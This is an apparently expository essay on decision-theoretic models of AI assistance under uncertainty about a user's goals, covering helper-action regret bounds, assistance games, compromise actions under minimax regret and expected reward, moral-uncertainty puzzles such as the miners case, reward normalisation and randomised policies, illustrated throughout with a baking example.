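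In this general model, the user may be so incompetent that their actions reveal little about the goal, the user may ignore useful help, and the assistant may make things worse. Fern and Tadepalli's *helper-action model* excludes all three possibilities. Each user action has a matching helper action, such as opening the door that the user is about to walk through. If the user finds the matching action acceptable for their goal, they take it and gain a bonus of 1. Otherwise they act as they would have without an assistant, with no penalty. An assistant that knew the goal would earn the bonus at every step, so regret is the number of suggestions the user declines.

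Now suppose that nothing happens by chance and that the user has exactly one acceptable action in each state for each goal. Every goal then has a single path from the start. Two paths coincide until their goals require different actions, so the paths together form a tree, called the *optimal trajectory tree*. Each node stands for a state and the goals still possible there.

The *rank* of the tree comes from working backwards from the ends of its branches:

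- A node at the end of a branch has rank 0.
- If one child of a node has a higher rank than all its other children, the node has the same rank as that child.
- If two or more children tie for the highest rank, the node's rank is one higher than theirs.

(Hydrologists grade rivers in nearly the same way. Two streams of equal order join to make a stream of the next order, while a smaller tributary changes nothing.)

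Fern and Tadepalli prove that the rank of the root equals the smallest worst-case regret. Let $W(v)$ be the smallest number of declined suggestions that the assistant can guarantee from node $v$, and let $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ be the children of $v$. If the assistant suggests the step towards $c_i$, the user either accepts or goes to another child at a cost of 1:

$$W(v)=\min_i\max\left\{W(c_i),\;1+\max_{j\neq i}W(c_j)\right\}$$

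At the end of a branch both $W$ and the rank are 0. Suppose they are equal at every child of $v$, and let $r$ be the highest rank among the children.

If only one child has rank $r$, the assistant suggests the step towards it. A user who accepts can cause at most $r$ further misses. A user who declines causes one miss but moves to a child of rank at most $r-1$, so the total is still at most $r$. The assistant cannot guarantee fewer, because the user may be heading for the child of rank $r$. If two children have rank $r$, the assistant can suggest only one of them, and a user heading for the other causes $1+r$ misses. In both cases $W(v)$ equals the rank of $v$, and the argument repeats up to the root.

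### Two kitchens with four dishes

Suppose the user is home and does the baking, while the assistant fetches a utensil before each step. This saves the user a trip if the utensil is the right one; otherwise it goes back in the drawer.

In the first kitchen, the user is making a loaf, rolls, a pizza or a calzone. The first step is to shape the dough by hand for a loaf or rolls, or to roll it flat for a pizza or a calzone. The second step determines which of the two remaining dishes the user makes. In the second kitchen, each step separates one dish from the rest. Focaccia goes into the oven at once, while the other doughs need kneading. After kneading, the user rolls out the dough for a pizza or leaves it to rise, and the risen dough becomes either rolls or a loaf.

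| Kitchen | Dishes still possible | Next step separates | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Loaf, rolls, pizza, calzone | Loaf and rolls from pizza and calzone | 2 |
| First | Loaf, rolls | Loaf from rolls | 1 |
| First | Pizza, calzone | Pizza from calzone | 1 |
| Second | Focaccia, pizza, rolls, loaf | Focaccia from the rest | 1 |
| Second | Pizza, rolls, loaf | Pizza from rolls and loaf | 1 |
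| Second | Rolls, loaf | Rolls from loaf | 1 |

In the first kitchen, the assistant will be wrong twice for some dish, whatever it fetches. In the second, it can always fetch the utensil for the larger group of dishes. If the user declines, only one dish remains possible and the assistant makes no more mistakes. The rank would still be 1 even if a thousand dishes separated one at a time. In a balanced tree, the rank is the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals. No tree can have a higher rank than that, because each increase in rank requires two branches of the rank below.

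Rank 0 means that the tree never forks. In every state along the way, the intersection test finds an action that is best under every goal.

The rank assumes that the assistant makes no random choices. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) relates the model to a standard problem in learning theory, in which a learner predicts labels one at a time and counts its mistakes. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) shows that, for learners who may randomise, the optimal bound in that problem depends on the expected length of a random branch of a tree instead of the length of the shortest. In the first kitchen, tossing a coin at each fork lowers the worst-case expected number of misses from 2 to 1.

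### A simple rule and the entropy bound

Finding the rank takes a complete tree. Fern and Tadepalli also analyse a much simpler *myopic policy*, which doesn't plan ahead and works even when events are random or the user has several acceptable actions. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the user has done. At each step, it suggests the action acceptable for the largest share of those goals, weighted by prior probability.

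Each time the assistant suggests an action $a$ and the user takes another action $b$ instead, the total prior probability of the goals on the list falls by at least half.

A user whose goal accepts $a$ would not have refused it, so the refusal rules out every goal that accepts $a$. If those goals had at least half of the remaining probability, at most half is left. If they had less than half, so did the goals that accept $b$, because the assistant suggested the action with the most support. Only goals that accept $b$ can remain after the user takes $b$, so less than half is left.

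After $n$ misses, the goals on the list have a total prior probability of at most $2^{-n}$. The true goal $g$ is always among them, so its own prior $P(g)$ is no larger than that, and $n\le\log_2(1/P(g))$. Averaging over the goals gives

$$\text{expected regret}\;\le\;\sum_g P(g)\log_2\frac{1}{P(g)}$$

The right-hand side is the *entropy* of the prior, the usual measure of uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely goals have an entropy of 2 bits. If the only possible goals are bread and pizza, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. The actual expected regret is only 0.1, because the assistant suggests the step for bread and is wrong one time in ten.

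The bound does not depend on the length of the task. An assistant that treats 1,000 goals as equally likely makes at most nine mistakes, whether the task takes twenty steps or twenty thousand. This holds for every goal, even if the goals are not equally likely. More generally, using the wrong prior adds at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the true prior and the assistant's own.

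No policy can do much better than this in every task. Fern and Tadepalli consider a balanced tree with equally likely goals, one at the end of each branch. At every fork the user is equally likely to go either way, so any suggestion is wrong half the time. With $|G|$ goals there are $\log_2|G|$ forks on each path, which gives an expected regret of $\tfrac12\log_2|G|$. They left open whether the remaining factor-of-two gap could be closed.

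When the user has only one acceptable action for each goal, the myopic policy has the lowest possible expected regret, because a suggestion affects neither what the user does next nor what the assistant learns from that action. Its worst case can still be poor. Suppose the probabilities in the second kitchen are 60% for focaccia, 25% for pizza, 10% for rolls and 5% for a loaf. The myopic policy prepares for focaccia, then pizza, then rolls, so a user who wants a loaf declines three times. The policy's expected regret is 0.6. Always fetching the utensil for the larger group (and for rolls at the last fork) limits the worst case to one miss but raises the expected regret to 0.9.

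### How hard the best policy is to find

Fern and Tadepalli also worked out how much computation the best policy requires. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and researchers believe neither kind has an efficient general method.

| Model | World | User | Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-goal | No random events | May act at random | Highest expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
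| Helper-action | Random events | Any that fits the model | Highest expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper-action | No random events | At most a fixed number of acceptable actions | Smallest worst-case regret | NP-complete |
| Helper-action | No random events | One acceptable action for each goal | Smallest worst-case regret | Polynomial time |

The hardness proof for the hidden-goal model uses a user whose behaviour reveals nothing about the goal until it is too late for the assistant to use the information. Each goal corresponds to one clause of a logical formula. The user and the assistant take turns setting the variables, the user at random, and the assistant earns a reward if the hidden clause is true. To be certain of the reward, the assistant has to make every clause true. Fern and Tadepalli call such cases pathological. A user whose actions reveal the goal early is much easier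 to help.

Even small tasks can call for some care. In one example, an assistant opens doors in a grid of rooms for a user who is fetching something, and two moves may both lead to the goal by a shortest route. From the bottom left-hand corner, the best policy opens at most one unwanted door, but opening the door on the right first can lead to two.

### When a wrong action does harm

The logarithmic bound comes from counting mistakes, so it can be adjusted for some changes in the loss per mistake. Fern and colleagues point out that if the bonuses are unequal, the bound grows by a factor equal to the largest bonus. By the same reasoning, if every declined suggestion also annoys the user, adding a fixed loss of $c$, the bound grows by a factor of $1+c$.

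It no longer holds when the assistant's action changes what the user can do afterwards. In the helper-action model, the assistant's suggestion doesn't affect the next state. If the assistant instead bakes a loaf for a user who wants pizza, it makes only one mistake, but that mistake causes a loss of 10, and the assistant learns what the user wanted only after the dough is gone. The argument that the myopic policy minimises expected regret also fails, because the assistant's choice now affects both the next state and the evidence it will see.

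The assumption that the user is competent matters just as much, because without it a declined suggestion would not rule out any goals. It is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann require, and it excludes their example of a user who hates bread but kneads dough.

The model fits autocomplete and folder suggestions well, since the user can ignore a bad suggestion. Fern and colleagues concede that practical assistants generally do not meet its assumptions easily. Their heuristics for the wider hidden-goal model worked well in experiments with people but come with no comparable guarantee.

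### When the preference changes every round

In Fern and Tadepalli's model, the goal stays fixed, so whatever the assistant learns from a mistake remains useful. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* removes this advantage by letting the preference change in each of $T$ rounds. Only the user sees the preference, so the user's action also serves as a signal to the assistant, which then responds. The paper's assistance regret compares the total reward the user and assistant earn with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, where one policy maps preferences to user actions and the other maps those actions to responses.

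If the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, efficient algorithms for the two players guarantee a fraction $1-1/e$, about 63%, of what the best pair would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds. The shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero. If the players agree beforehand on a code in which strings of user actions stand for assistant policies, the total shortfall grows only as about $\sqrt{T}$.

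The missing 37% comes from a limit on computation. With $k$ signals and a fixed rule for answering them, the assistant has at most $k$ different responses, each of which satisfies some set of preferences. Choosing the $k$ responses that together satisfy the most preferences is the maximum coverage problem, and it is NP-hard to guarantee more than $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of the best possible coverage. The paper shows that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in general unless RP = NP, which most researchers believe is false.

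The results are much worse if nature is *adaptive*, meaning that it can choose each preference after seeing how the players behaved in earlier rounds. Suppose there are $N\ge 3$ preferences but only $N-1$ signals, and the players earn 1 when the assistant's response matches the preference and 0 otherwise. The assistant can match a preference more than half the time only if it gives the matching response to some signal with probability above one half. Each signal can meet this condition for only one preference, so the assistant matches at least one preference at most half the time. Nature picks that preference, and the players earn at most one half per round on average.

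In hindsight, a fixed pair of policies could have given up the rarest preference and matched all the others, earning at least $(N-1)/N$ per round. The regret is therefore at least

$$\left(\frac{N-1}{N}-\frac12\right)T=\frac{N-2}{2N}\,T$$

With three dishes and two signals, this is one sixth of a dinner every evening, however long the arrangement lasts. Compared with an assistant that knew each evening's preference, the loss is at least half a dinner. The same argument works whenever there are at least two signals but fewer signals than preferences, since nature can restrict itself to one more preference than there are signals. The players cannot avoid linear regret even if they know which preferences nature will use.

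An adaptive nature is a very pessimistic model of a user, because a user's tastes may shift in response to the assistant but seldom shift to whatever it is worst at providing. The shortage of signals is more realistic, and it causes losses even when the preferences are fixed in advance. If the user wants each of the three dishes equally often but has only two signals, even with the best code the assistant serves the wrong dish one evening in three.

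## When is a compromise action the right choice?

A compromise action gives an acceptable result under every candidate reward but the best result under none. Three rules are commonly used to decide whether to take one. The *expected reward* rule picks the policy with the highest average value, weighting each candidate by its probability. *Maximin* picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across the candidates, and *minimax regret* picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

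In the dough example, focaccia is the best choice under all three rules. It has the highest expected reward and the smallest maximum regret, and it is the only option that cannot be worth 0.

### A user with an upset stomach

The rules lead to different choices when the assistant considers a third candidate. Suppose the user may have an upset stomach and be able to eat only plain crackers. Crackers would be worth 1 to this user, and also to a user who wanted bread or pizza.

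| Option | Value if bread | Value if pizza | Value if upset stomach | Worst value | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaf | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Pizza | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Focaccia | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Plain crackers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Leave the dough alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Maximin chooses the crackers, because every other option could be worth 0. Minimax regret still chooses the focaccia. No action earns more than 1 from a user with an upset stomach, so the focaccia's regret in that case is only 1. The choice that maximizes expected reward depends on the prior. If bread and pizza are equally likely, it is the focaccia unless the probability of an upset stomach is above 5/6.

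The usual complaint about maximin is that planning for the worst case often produces policies that do badly in most of the possible cases, as Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) point out in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) prefer minimax regret because it counts a low value against a policy only if another policy would do better under the same reward.

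Maximin's choice can also change when we add the same amount to every value in a column, even though this doesn't affect what any user would choose. If we add 5 to every value in the upset-stomach column, focaccia's worst value rises to 5 while the crackers' stays at 1, so maximin switches to focaccia. The other two rules' choices stay the same, because the change raises every option's expected value equally and leaves every regret as it was.

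Minimax regret has its own weakness, because adding an option nobody would take can change the choice. In the two-candidate case, for example, the assistant might also be able to make a pizza with a truffle that the user has been saving. This pizza would be worth 20 if the user wants pizza and −20 if the user wants bread. Its maximum regret is 30, so the assistant won't make it. But with it available, the best attainable value for a user who wants pizza is 20, so focaccia's regret in that case rises from 4 to 14. A plain pizza has a regret of 10 under both candidates, so it becomes the choice. Focaccia remains the choice under maximin and under expected reward at even odds.

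Minimax regret can also settle for a very poor compromise. If focaccia were worth 1 instead of 6, its maximum regret would be 9, still lower than the 10 of a loaf or a pizza, although guessing would earn 5 on average. (An assistant that may toss a coin between loaf and pizza does better than that focaccia under both candidates.)

Suppose each candidate has its own dish, worth 10 under that candidate and 0 under the others, and a compromise is worth $c$ under all of them. The expected reward rule picks the compromise when $c/10$ is greater than the probability of the likeliest candidate. Focaccia, which is worth 6, is the right choice under this rule if bread and pizza are both less than 60% likely. With ten equally likely dishes, a compromise only has to be worth more than 1.

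The choice between the rules depends largely on whether the assistant has a prior it can defend. If it does, I see little reason in these examples to prefer anything to expected reward. Rigter and colleagues argue for regret when the assistant has no such prior, or when the worst shortfall matters most. Their example is medical decisions, where regulators have to examine a policy before anyone uses it.

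### The drug case and the miners

Philosophers have long discussed choices in which the right act is known not to be the best one. One example, about a doctor choosing between drugs, goes back to *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991). Littlejohn describes Michael Zimmerman's adaptation of it in *Critical Notice Living with Uncertainty*. The doctor has three drugs. Drug B will partly cure the patient. Of drugs A and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill, but the doctor cannot tell from the evidence which is which.

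| Option | Value if A cures | Value if C cures | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The doctor's table has the same form as the assistant's, although the doctor is unsure about the drugs rather than the user's wishes. Expected value, maximin and minimax regret all select drug B, even though the doctor knows that another drug would be better. Drug A has a higher expected value than drug B only if the doctor is more than 14/15 (about 93%) sure that drug A cures.

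In the miners puzzle, ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and flood water is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one drowns all ten, and leaving both open drowns one. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five miners on average and leaving both open saves nine. The example comes from the philosopher Donald Regan (not the Regan of Regan and Boutilier).

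In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) thinks the rescuers clearly ought to leave both shafts open, even though this has no chance of being the best act. He uses the case to argue against the tempting rule of doing whatever is most likely to be the best act, since that rule could never recommend leaving both open.

### The argument against the compromise

Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, turn the miners into a paradox:

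1. The rescuers ought to leave both shafts open.
2. If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block shaft A.
3. If the miners are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block shaft B.
4. The miners are in shaft A or in shaft B.
5. So either the rescuers ought to block shaft A or they ought to block shaft B.

Line 5 seems to follow from lines 2 to 4, and it contradicts line 1. The same argument applies to the dough. The user wants either bread or pizza. If the user wants bread, the assistant ought to bake a loaf, and if the user wants pizza, it ought to bake a pizza. It seems to follow that the assistant ought not to bake focaccia.

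*Objectivists* hold that one ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown, so they reject line 1, the claim that the rescuers ought to leave both shafts open. One objection is that nobody can follow this advice without knowing the facts. G. E. Moore replied that we may be justified in saying we ought to do something if it is probably the best act. But Kolodny and MacFarlane note that this reply doesn't justify leaving both shafts open, because the rescuers are certain that doing so is not the best act.

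They doubt Moore's reply even in ordinary cases. A driver approaches a blind crossing on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, and if there is none, speeding through would be best. The driver still shouldn't speed. If the danger were a mud puddle instead of a collision, speeding might be fine, although the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes would be the same. The right choice therefore depends on how much better or worse the outcomes are, not just on how they rank.

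Objectivists have a better reply. Littlejohn suggests that they can treat "give drug B" as a *conditional* obligation, meaning what the doctor ought to do given that she doesn't know which drug cures. He compares this to advising a student who would do best in law but will certainly study philosophy. A conscientious adviser can recommend a good philosophy programme while believing that law would be better. Littlejohn thinks objectivists still owe an account of how such obligations work, but the reply supports the compromise in practice because the doctor still gives drug B.

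*Subjectivists* hold that one ought to do what is best in light of what one knows. They keep line 1 and reject line 2 or line 3. They have difficulty explaining advice. Suppose someone who knows that the miners are in shaft A tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." Subjectivists read this as a claim about what the rescuers' own evidence supports, which the rescuers had already judged correctly. Yet the adviser seems both to be right and to disagree with them.

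Splitting "ought" into an objective and a subjective sense would leave the adviser and the rescuers talking past each other. Kolodny and MacFarlane also show that two senses aren't enough. In their variant, an adviser doesn't know where the miners are but understands the water better than the rescuers do. He knows that if they block shaft A, exactly one miner will die wherever the miners are, while each of the other options will save everyone or no one. He rightly says that the rescuers ought to block shaft A. His "ought" fits neither sense, because blocking shaft A isn't the best act given either all the facts or the rescuers' evidence.

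Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that the argument is invalid. They reject *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P", for sentences of this kind, but argue that we can still rely on it in most everyday cases. Charlow (2013), in *What we know and what to do*, replies that rejecting modus ponens solves one version of the puzzle but leaves the underlying puzzle unsolved. Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, starts from the two features that Kolodny and MacFarlane ask any theory to explain, the failure of modus ponens and the dependence of "ought" on a body of information.

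An assistant can avoid wrongly ruling out a compromise without settling the logic. If the user wants bread, a loaf is better than focaccia, and if the user wants pizza, a pizza is better. Focaccia would be ruled out only if the same alternative were better in both cases, and neither is.

A related mistake is to commit to a vaguer plan. The blog post *monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020) argues that even if one of the two shafts is the right one to block, it doesn't follow that the rescuers ought to block a shaft, even in the objective sense of "ought". The shaft they would actually block might be the wrong one, which would be worse than blocking neither. An assistant that first decides to make "a proper loaf or a proper pizza" and chooses between them later runs the same risk.

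### Uncertainty about values and about one's own arithmetic

Zimmerman (2006), in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?*, defends a refined version of the expected-value view. As Littlejohn explains, Zimmerman's later book *Living with Uncertainty* accounts for uncertainty about both whether an outcome will happen and how good it is, which makes the view similar to planning under reward uncertainty. Littlejohn worries that if the agent's beliefs about what is valuable are badly wrong, the view may permit acts that are plainly wrong. Similarly, an assistant whose list of candidate rewards is badly wrong can correctly compute a compromise between rewards that the user doesn't have.

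Littlejohn also uses a drug case to argue against the expected-value view. Without treatment, a patient will feel very ill for a few days (−100). Drug B will make her feel much better (+40). Of two other drugs, one cures quickly (+80) and one kills slowly (−200). A statistics professor will tell the doctor which one cures if the doctor can solve a probability problem. If the doctor answers wrongly, the professor will toss a mental coin to decide whether to tell the truth. The doctor answers 75%, and the professor names drug A as the cure.

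The answer is correct, so the evidence, properly worked out, shows that drug A cures. Littlejohn would still give drug B, because he might have got the sum wrong. If $c$ is the probability that the answer is right, drug A cures with probability $(1+c)/2$ and has an expected value of $140c-60$. This exceeds drug B's value of 40 only if the doctor's confidence $c$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. A compromise can therefore be the right choice for an assistant that doubts its own calculations, even if those calculations point to a single best action.

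### Methods that never find a compromise

Some planning methods only consider policies that are best under at least one candidate reward. These methods cannot find a compromise action, however good it is, because it isn't the best under any candidate.

With *Thompson sampling*, for example, the assistant draws one candidate reward at random according to its probability and follows the best policy for that reward. At even odds, this earns an average of 5 in the dough example, where focaccia earns 6. It saves an average of five miners instead of nine, and in Zimmerman's drug case it has an expected value of −25 instead of 40. Following the most probable candidate also never selects the compromise, and neither does choosing the action that is best under the most candidates. In the fork, where kneading rules out focaccia, all these methods knead the dough.

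Sampling one candidate reward and acting on it makes more sense when the same choice comes up many times. Baking a loaf reveals what the user wanted, while baking focaccia, the compromise, does not. A bad dinner today may therefore lead to better ones later, but not if there is only one piece of dough.

A method can sample rewards while learning and still end with a compromise. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) keep a probability model of the reward, repeatedly sample from it, and find a nearly optimal policy for each sample. They use these policies only to decide what to ask the user. When the questions stop, they plan for the mean reward.

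The mean reward is the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities. If the assistant learns nothing more, the best policy for the mean reward has the highest expected reward. In the dough example, that policy is to bake focaccia. Choosing the most central candidate from the list is no substitute for averaging, because the assistant would still be following a single candidate.

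### Which compromises are nondominated

Regan and Boutilier speed up the search for a minimax regret policy by using *nondominated policies*, which are optimal for at least one possible reward. These can include compromises, because Regan and Boutilier's set of possible rewards is a convex polytope, which contains every weighted average of its members. Focaccia is optimal for any average of the bread and pizza rewards that gives bread a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. It is therefore nondominated in the polytope, though not in a list that contains only the two original rewards.

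Adding the averages doesn't change any policy's maximum regret, because a policy's regret is always greatest at a corner of the polytope. The assistant can therefore include the averages in the calculation even if it doesn't believe any user has such a mixed reward.

A compromise is optimal for some weighted average of the candidate rewards exactly when no other policy, including random ones, is better under every candidate. To see why, plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its values under the candidates. The points form a convex set, because choosing at random between two policies can give any point on the line segment between them. If no point in the set is higher than the compromise in every coordinate, a flat surface through the compromise separates the set from all the points that are higher in every coordinate. The slope of that surface gives the weights of the average.

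Focaccia passes this test at a value of 6 but would fail at 4, because a coin toss between the loaf and the pizza has an expected value of 5 under both candidate rewards.

An algorithm can also miss the best compromise if it considers only mixtures of nondominated policies. Regan and Boutilier credit Xu and Mannor with a linear program that has this restriction. The restriction is safe for a polytope of rewards, since some such mixture always achieves the minimax regret. It isn't safe for the bare list of two rewards, because the best mixture of loaf and pizza has a maximum regret of 5. Regan and Boutilier's own programs let the assistant choose any policy and use the nondominated policies only to measure regret. Even if regret is measured against just the loaf and the pizza, such a program finds the focaccia, which has a maximum regret of 4.

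The number of nondominated policies depends mostly on how many separate numbers define the reward. Regan and Boutilier's random tasks with 64 states had, on average, about 2 nondominated policies when two numbers defined the reward, 10 with four, 760 with six and 6,100 with eight. Finding them all took an average of about one second with two numbers and more than 22 hours with eight. In a separate test, where the reward always depended on two attributes of the state, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies only from about 3 to 11.

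A partial set of policies is often enough. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier build one by repeatedly finding the reward for which the policies collected so far fall furthest short of the optimum, and adding the best policy for that reward. If the largest shortfall left is $\varepsilon$, the policy they compute has a maximum regret at most $2\varepsilon$ above the minimax regret. In their tests, 500 policies reduced the shortfall to well under 1% of its initial value. In the dough example, if the set starts with the loaf and the pizza, the largest shortfall is 1, at the equal average, and the method adds focaccia.

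### When the scales don't match

The main objection to this reasoning is that values under different candidate rewards may not be comparable. Multiplying every value under the pizza reward by ten doesn't change what a user who wants pizza would choose, but it makes minimax regret select pizza instead of focaccia. The expected reward rule also switches to pizza, because at even odds the loaf is then worth 5, the pizza 50 and the focaccia 33.

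One response is to put the candidate rewards on the same scale before comparing them. If we rescale each reward so that its worst option is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, the factor of ten disappears, and focaccia is worth 0.6 under both candidates and wins again.

Philosophers face the same difficulty when someone is unsure which moral theory is true, since two theories may have no common unit of value. Several of their proposals carry over to rewards:

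- *Range normalisation* sets the worst and best options to 0 and 1, as above. It assumes that equally much is at stake under every candidate.
- *Variance normalisation* divides each candidate's values by their standard deviation across the options. It assumes that the options are equally spread out under every candidate, and it needs a way to count them.
- *Ranking* gives an option points for each alternative it beats under each candidate, with half a point for a tie. It assumes that only the order of the options matters.
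- *Bargaining* measures gains from an agreed starting point and multiplies them together. Multiplying one candidate's values by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same. It assumes that the starting point is the right one.

Another proposal is simply to follow the most probable theory. This needs no common scale, but it can never choose a compromise.

The table shows what each method chooses when all the candidates are equally likely and the assistant makes no random choices. The starting point for bargaining is leaving the dough alone.

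| Method | Bread and pizza, with pizza values multiplied by ten | Bread, pizza and upset stomach, original values |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, no rescaling | Pizza | Focaccia |
| Range normalisation | Focaccia | Focaccia and crackers tie |
| Variance normalisation | Focaccia | Focaccia, by 0.4% |
| Ranking | Focaccia | Crackers |
| Bargaining | Focaccia | Crackers |

All four methods bring the focaccia back in the first case. In the second, they make the crackers look much better than before. A user with an upset stomach gains at most 1 from anything the assistant does, but range normalisation treats that 1 as equal to the 10 that another user would gain from a loaf. Minimax regret after range normalisation even selects the crackers, with a maximum regret of 0.9 against 1 for focaccia. This is reasonable if the original units were meaningless, but otherwise the rescaling discards the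 information that this user has little to gain.

Normalised values can also depend on options that the assistant would never choose. Suppose there is an old frozen pizza in the kitchen. A user who wants bread would ignore it (0), but one who wants pizza would eat it and fall ill (−90). The pizza reward now ranges from −90 to 10, so range normalisation gives the loaf a value of 0.9 for a user who wants pizza. If both users are equally likely, the loaf's average rises to 0.95, ahead of focaccia at 0.78. Variance normalisation depends on how the options are listed. If the list in the three-candidate case includes a second way of wasting the dough, the crackers overtake the focaccia by about 3%.

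Ranking the outcomes avoids units, but an agent that did this would choose the focaccia in the two-candidate case whether the focaccia was worth 9.9 or 0.1. As with the blind crossing and the mud puddle, the order of the outcomes doesn't show how bad a mistake would be.

Evidence from the user can help determine the reward scale, but how we interpret that evidence can also depend on the scale. *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018) considers advice in which the user recommends an action and names the outcome that justifies it. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1% chance of winning 101. A user who recommends buying it would name the win. Adding 101 to every reward doesn't change the best decision, but the formula for identifying the justifying outcome then selects losing. Benavent and Zanuttini correct for this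 by including the value of the worst state in the formula, which requires no extra input from the user.

That correction sets the zero point of one reward, but comparing two candidates also requires a common unit. Something that has the same value under every candidate can provide that unit. Suppose an hour of the user's time is worth the same whether the user wants bread or pizza. If a user who wants bread would wait up to an hour for a loaf, and a user who wants pizza would wait up to an hour for a pizza, the two tens in the table are equal. If the user who wants pizza would wait up to ten hours, multiplying the pizza values by ten is correct, and the assistant should bake the pizza.

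## When does choosing at random help?

Choosing between a loaf and a pizza by a fair coin toss has an expected value of 5 whichever the user wants, so it is worse than focaccia worth 6 but better than focaccia worth 4.

Randomising works less well as the number of opposed candidates grows. When each of $n$ candidates has its own dish and gives no value to the others, an even mixture of the dishes is worth only $10/n$ under each candidate, and no other mixture does better in the worst case. Each pizza topping, by contrast, is bad under just one candidate, so the expected regret of a random choice is $10/n$, and randomising works better as $n$ grows.

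### Why a coin cannot raise expected reward

Take a fixed prior $P$ and let $U(\pi)=\sum_i P(i)\,V_i^{\pi}$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$. An assistant that follows policy $\pi_k$ with probability $q_k$ has an expected reward of

$$\sum_k q_k\,U(\pi_k)\;\le\;\max_k U(\pi_k)$$

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so at least one policy in the mixture does as well as the mixture. Randomising between tied policies neither helps nor hurts. The same holds for an assistant that randomises at every step, even if it learns along the way, because it could draw all its random numbers before starting, which amounts to choosing at random between deterministic policies.

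*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard theorem for endless tasks. If the agent maximises a discounted sum of a single reward, some optimal policy makes no random choices and depends only on the current state. The theorem applies to an assistant that learns nothing more about its user, since it can treat the average of the candidate rewards as a single reward.

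People often randomise anyway. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, review evidence that people and animals use *probability matching*, choosing each option in proportion to the reward it gives. If 90% of users want bread, an assistant that matches by baking bread 90% of the time is right in 82% of cases, compared with 90% if it always bakes bread.

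### Why a coin can lower maximum regret

Roijers and colleagues note that the best policy may have to be random when a non-linear rule combines several rewards. Maximum regret is such a rule. If $r_i(k)$ is the regret of option $k$ under candidate $i$, then

$$\max_i\sum_k q_k\,r_i(k)\;\le\;\sum_k q_k\,\max_i r_i(k)$$

The left side is the maximum regret of the mixture, and the right side is the average of the options' own maximum regrets. For the coin between loaf and pizza, these values are 5 and 10. The coin helps because each option fails a different user. A coin between baking a loaf and leaving the dough alone doesn't help, because both options fail the user who wants pizza, so the maximum regret stays at 10.

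Choosing at random can also lower the maximum regret when a compromise suits one candidate better than the other. Suppose focaccia is worth 8 to a user who wants bread and 4 to one who wants pizza. Always baking focaccia has a maximum regret of 6. If the assistant instead bakes focaccia with probability 5/7 and a pizza with probability 2/7, the expected value is 40/7 under both candidates, and the maximum regret falls to about 4.3, the lowest any policy can achieve. But if the two candidates are equally likely, always baking focaccia has an expected reward of 6, about 0.3 more than the mixture.

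### Before and after the toss

The coin's regret of 5 is its expected regret before the toss. Half the time the user gets the right dish, with a regret of 0, and half the time the wrong one, with a regret of 10. If focaccia were worth 4.5, its regret would be 5.5 every time. An assistant that minimises maximum expected regret would then choose the coin, even though it leaves the user with a useless dinner half the time.

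Tossing a coin lowers the worst expected regret to 5 if the user's wish doesn't depend on the result. If an opponent could choose the wish after seeing the coin, the regret would be 10, and randomising would never help. A real user has usually settled on bread or pizza before the toss, which supports using the lower figure.

Economists have had the same dispute about bets. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the urn with known contents, whichever colour they have to name. Howard Raiffa replied that year that a coin toss removes the difference. If a bettor names red on heads and black on tails, the bet matches whatever ball comes out of the unknown urn with a probability of one half, as with the known urn. So there is no reason to pay more to bet on the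 known urn. An assistant with no idea how likely bread is can use a coin in the same way to get a known 50% chance of baking the right dish.

One objection is that the protection disappears once the coin lands. A bettor whose coin shows heads now holds a plain bet on red from the unknown urn, the bet that seemed unattractive to begin with. Similarly, once the assistant's coin selects the loaf, the assistant faces a maximum regret of 10, and if it applied its rule again it would want to keep tossing. It has to commit to the result of the first toss. An assistant that maximises expected reward at even odds needs no such commitment, because it ranks the loaf, the pizza and the coin equally when there is no focaccia.

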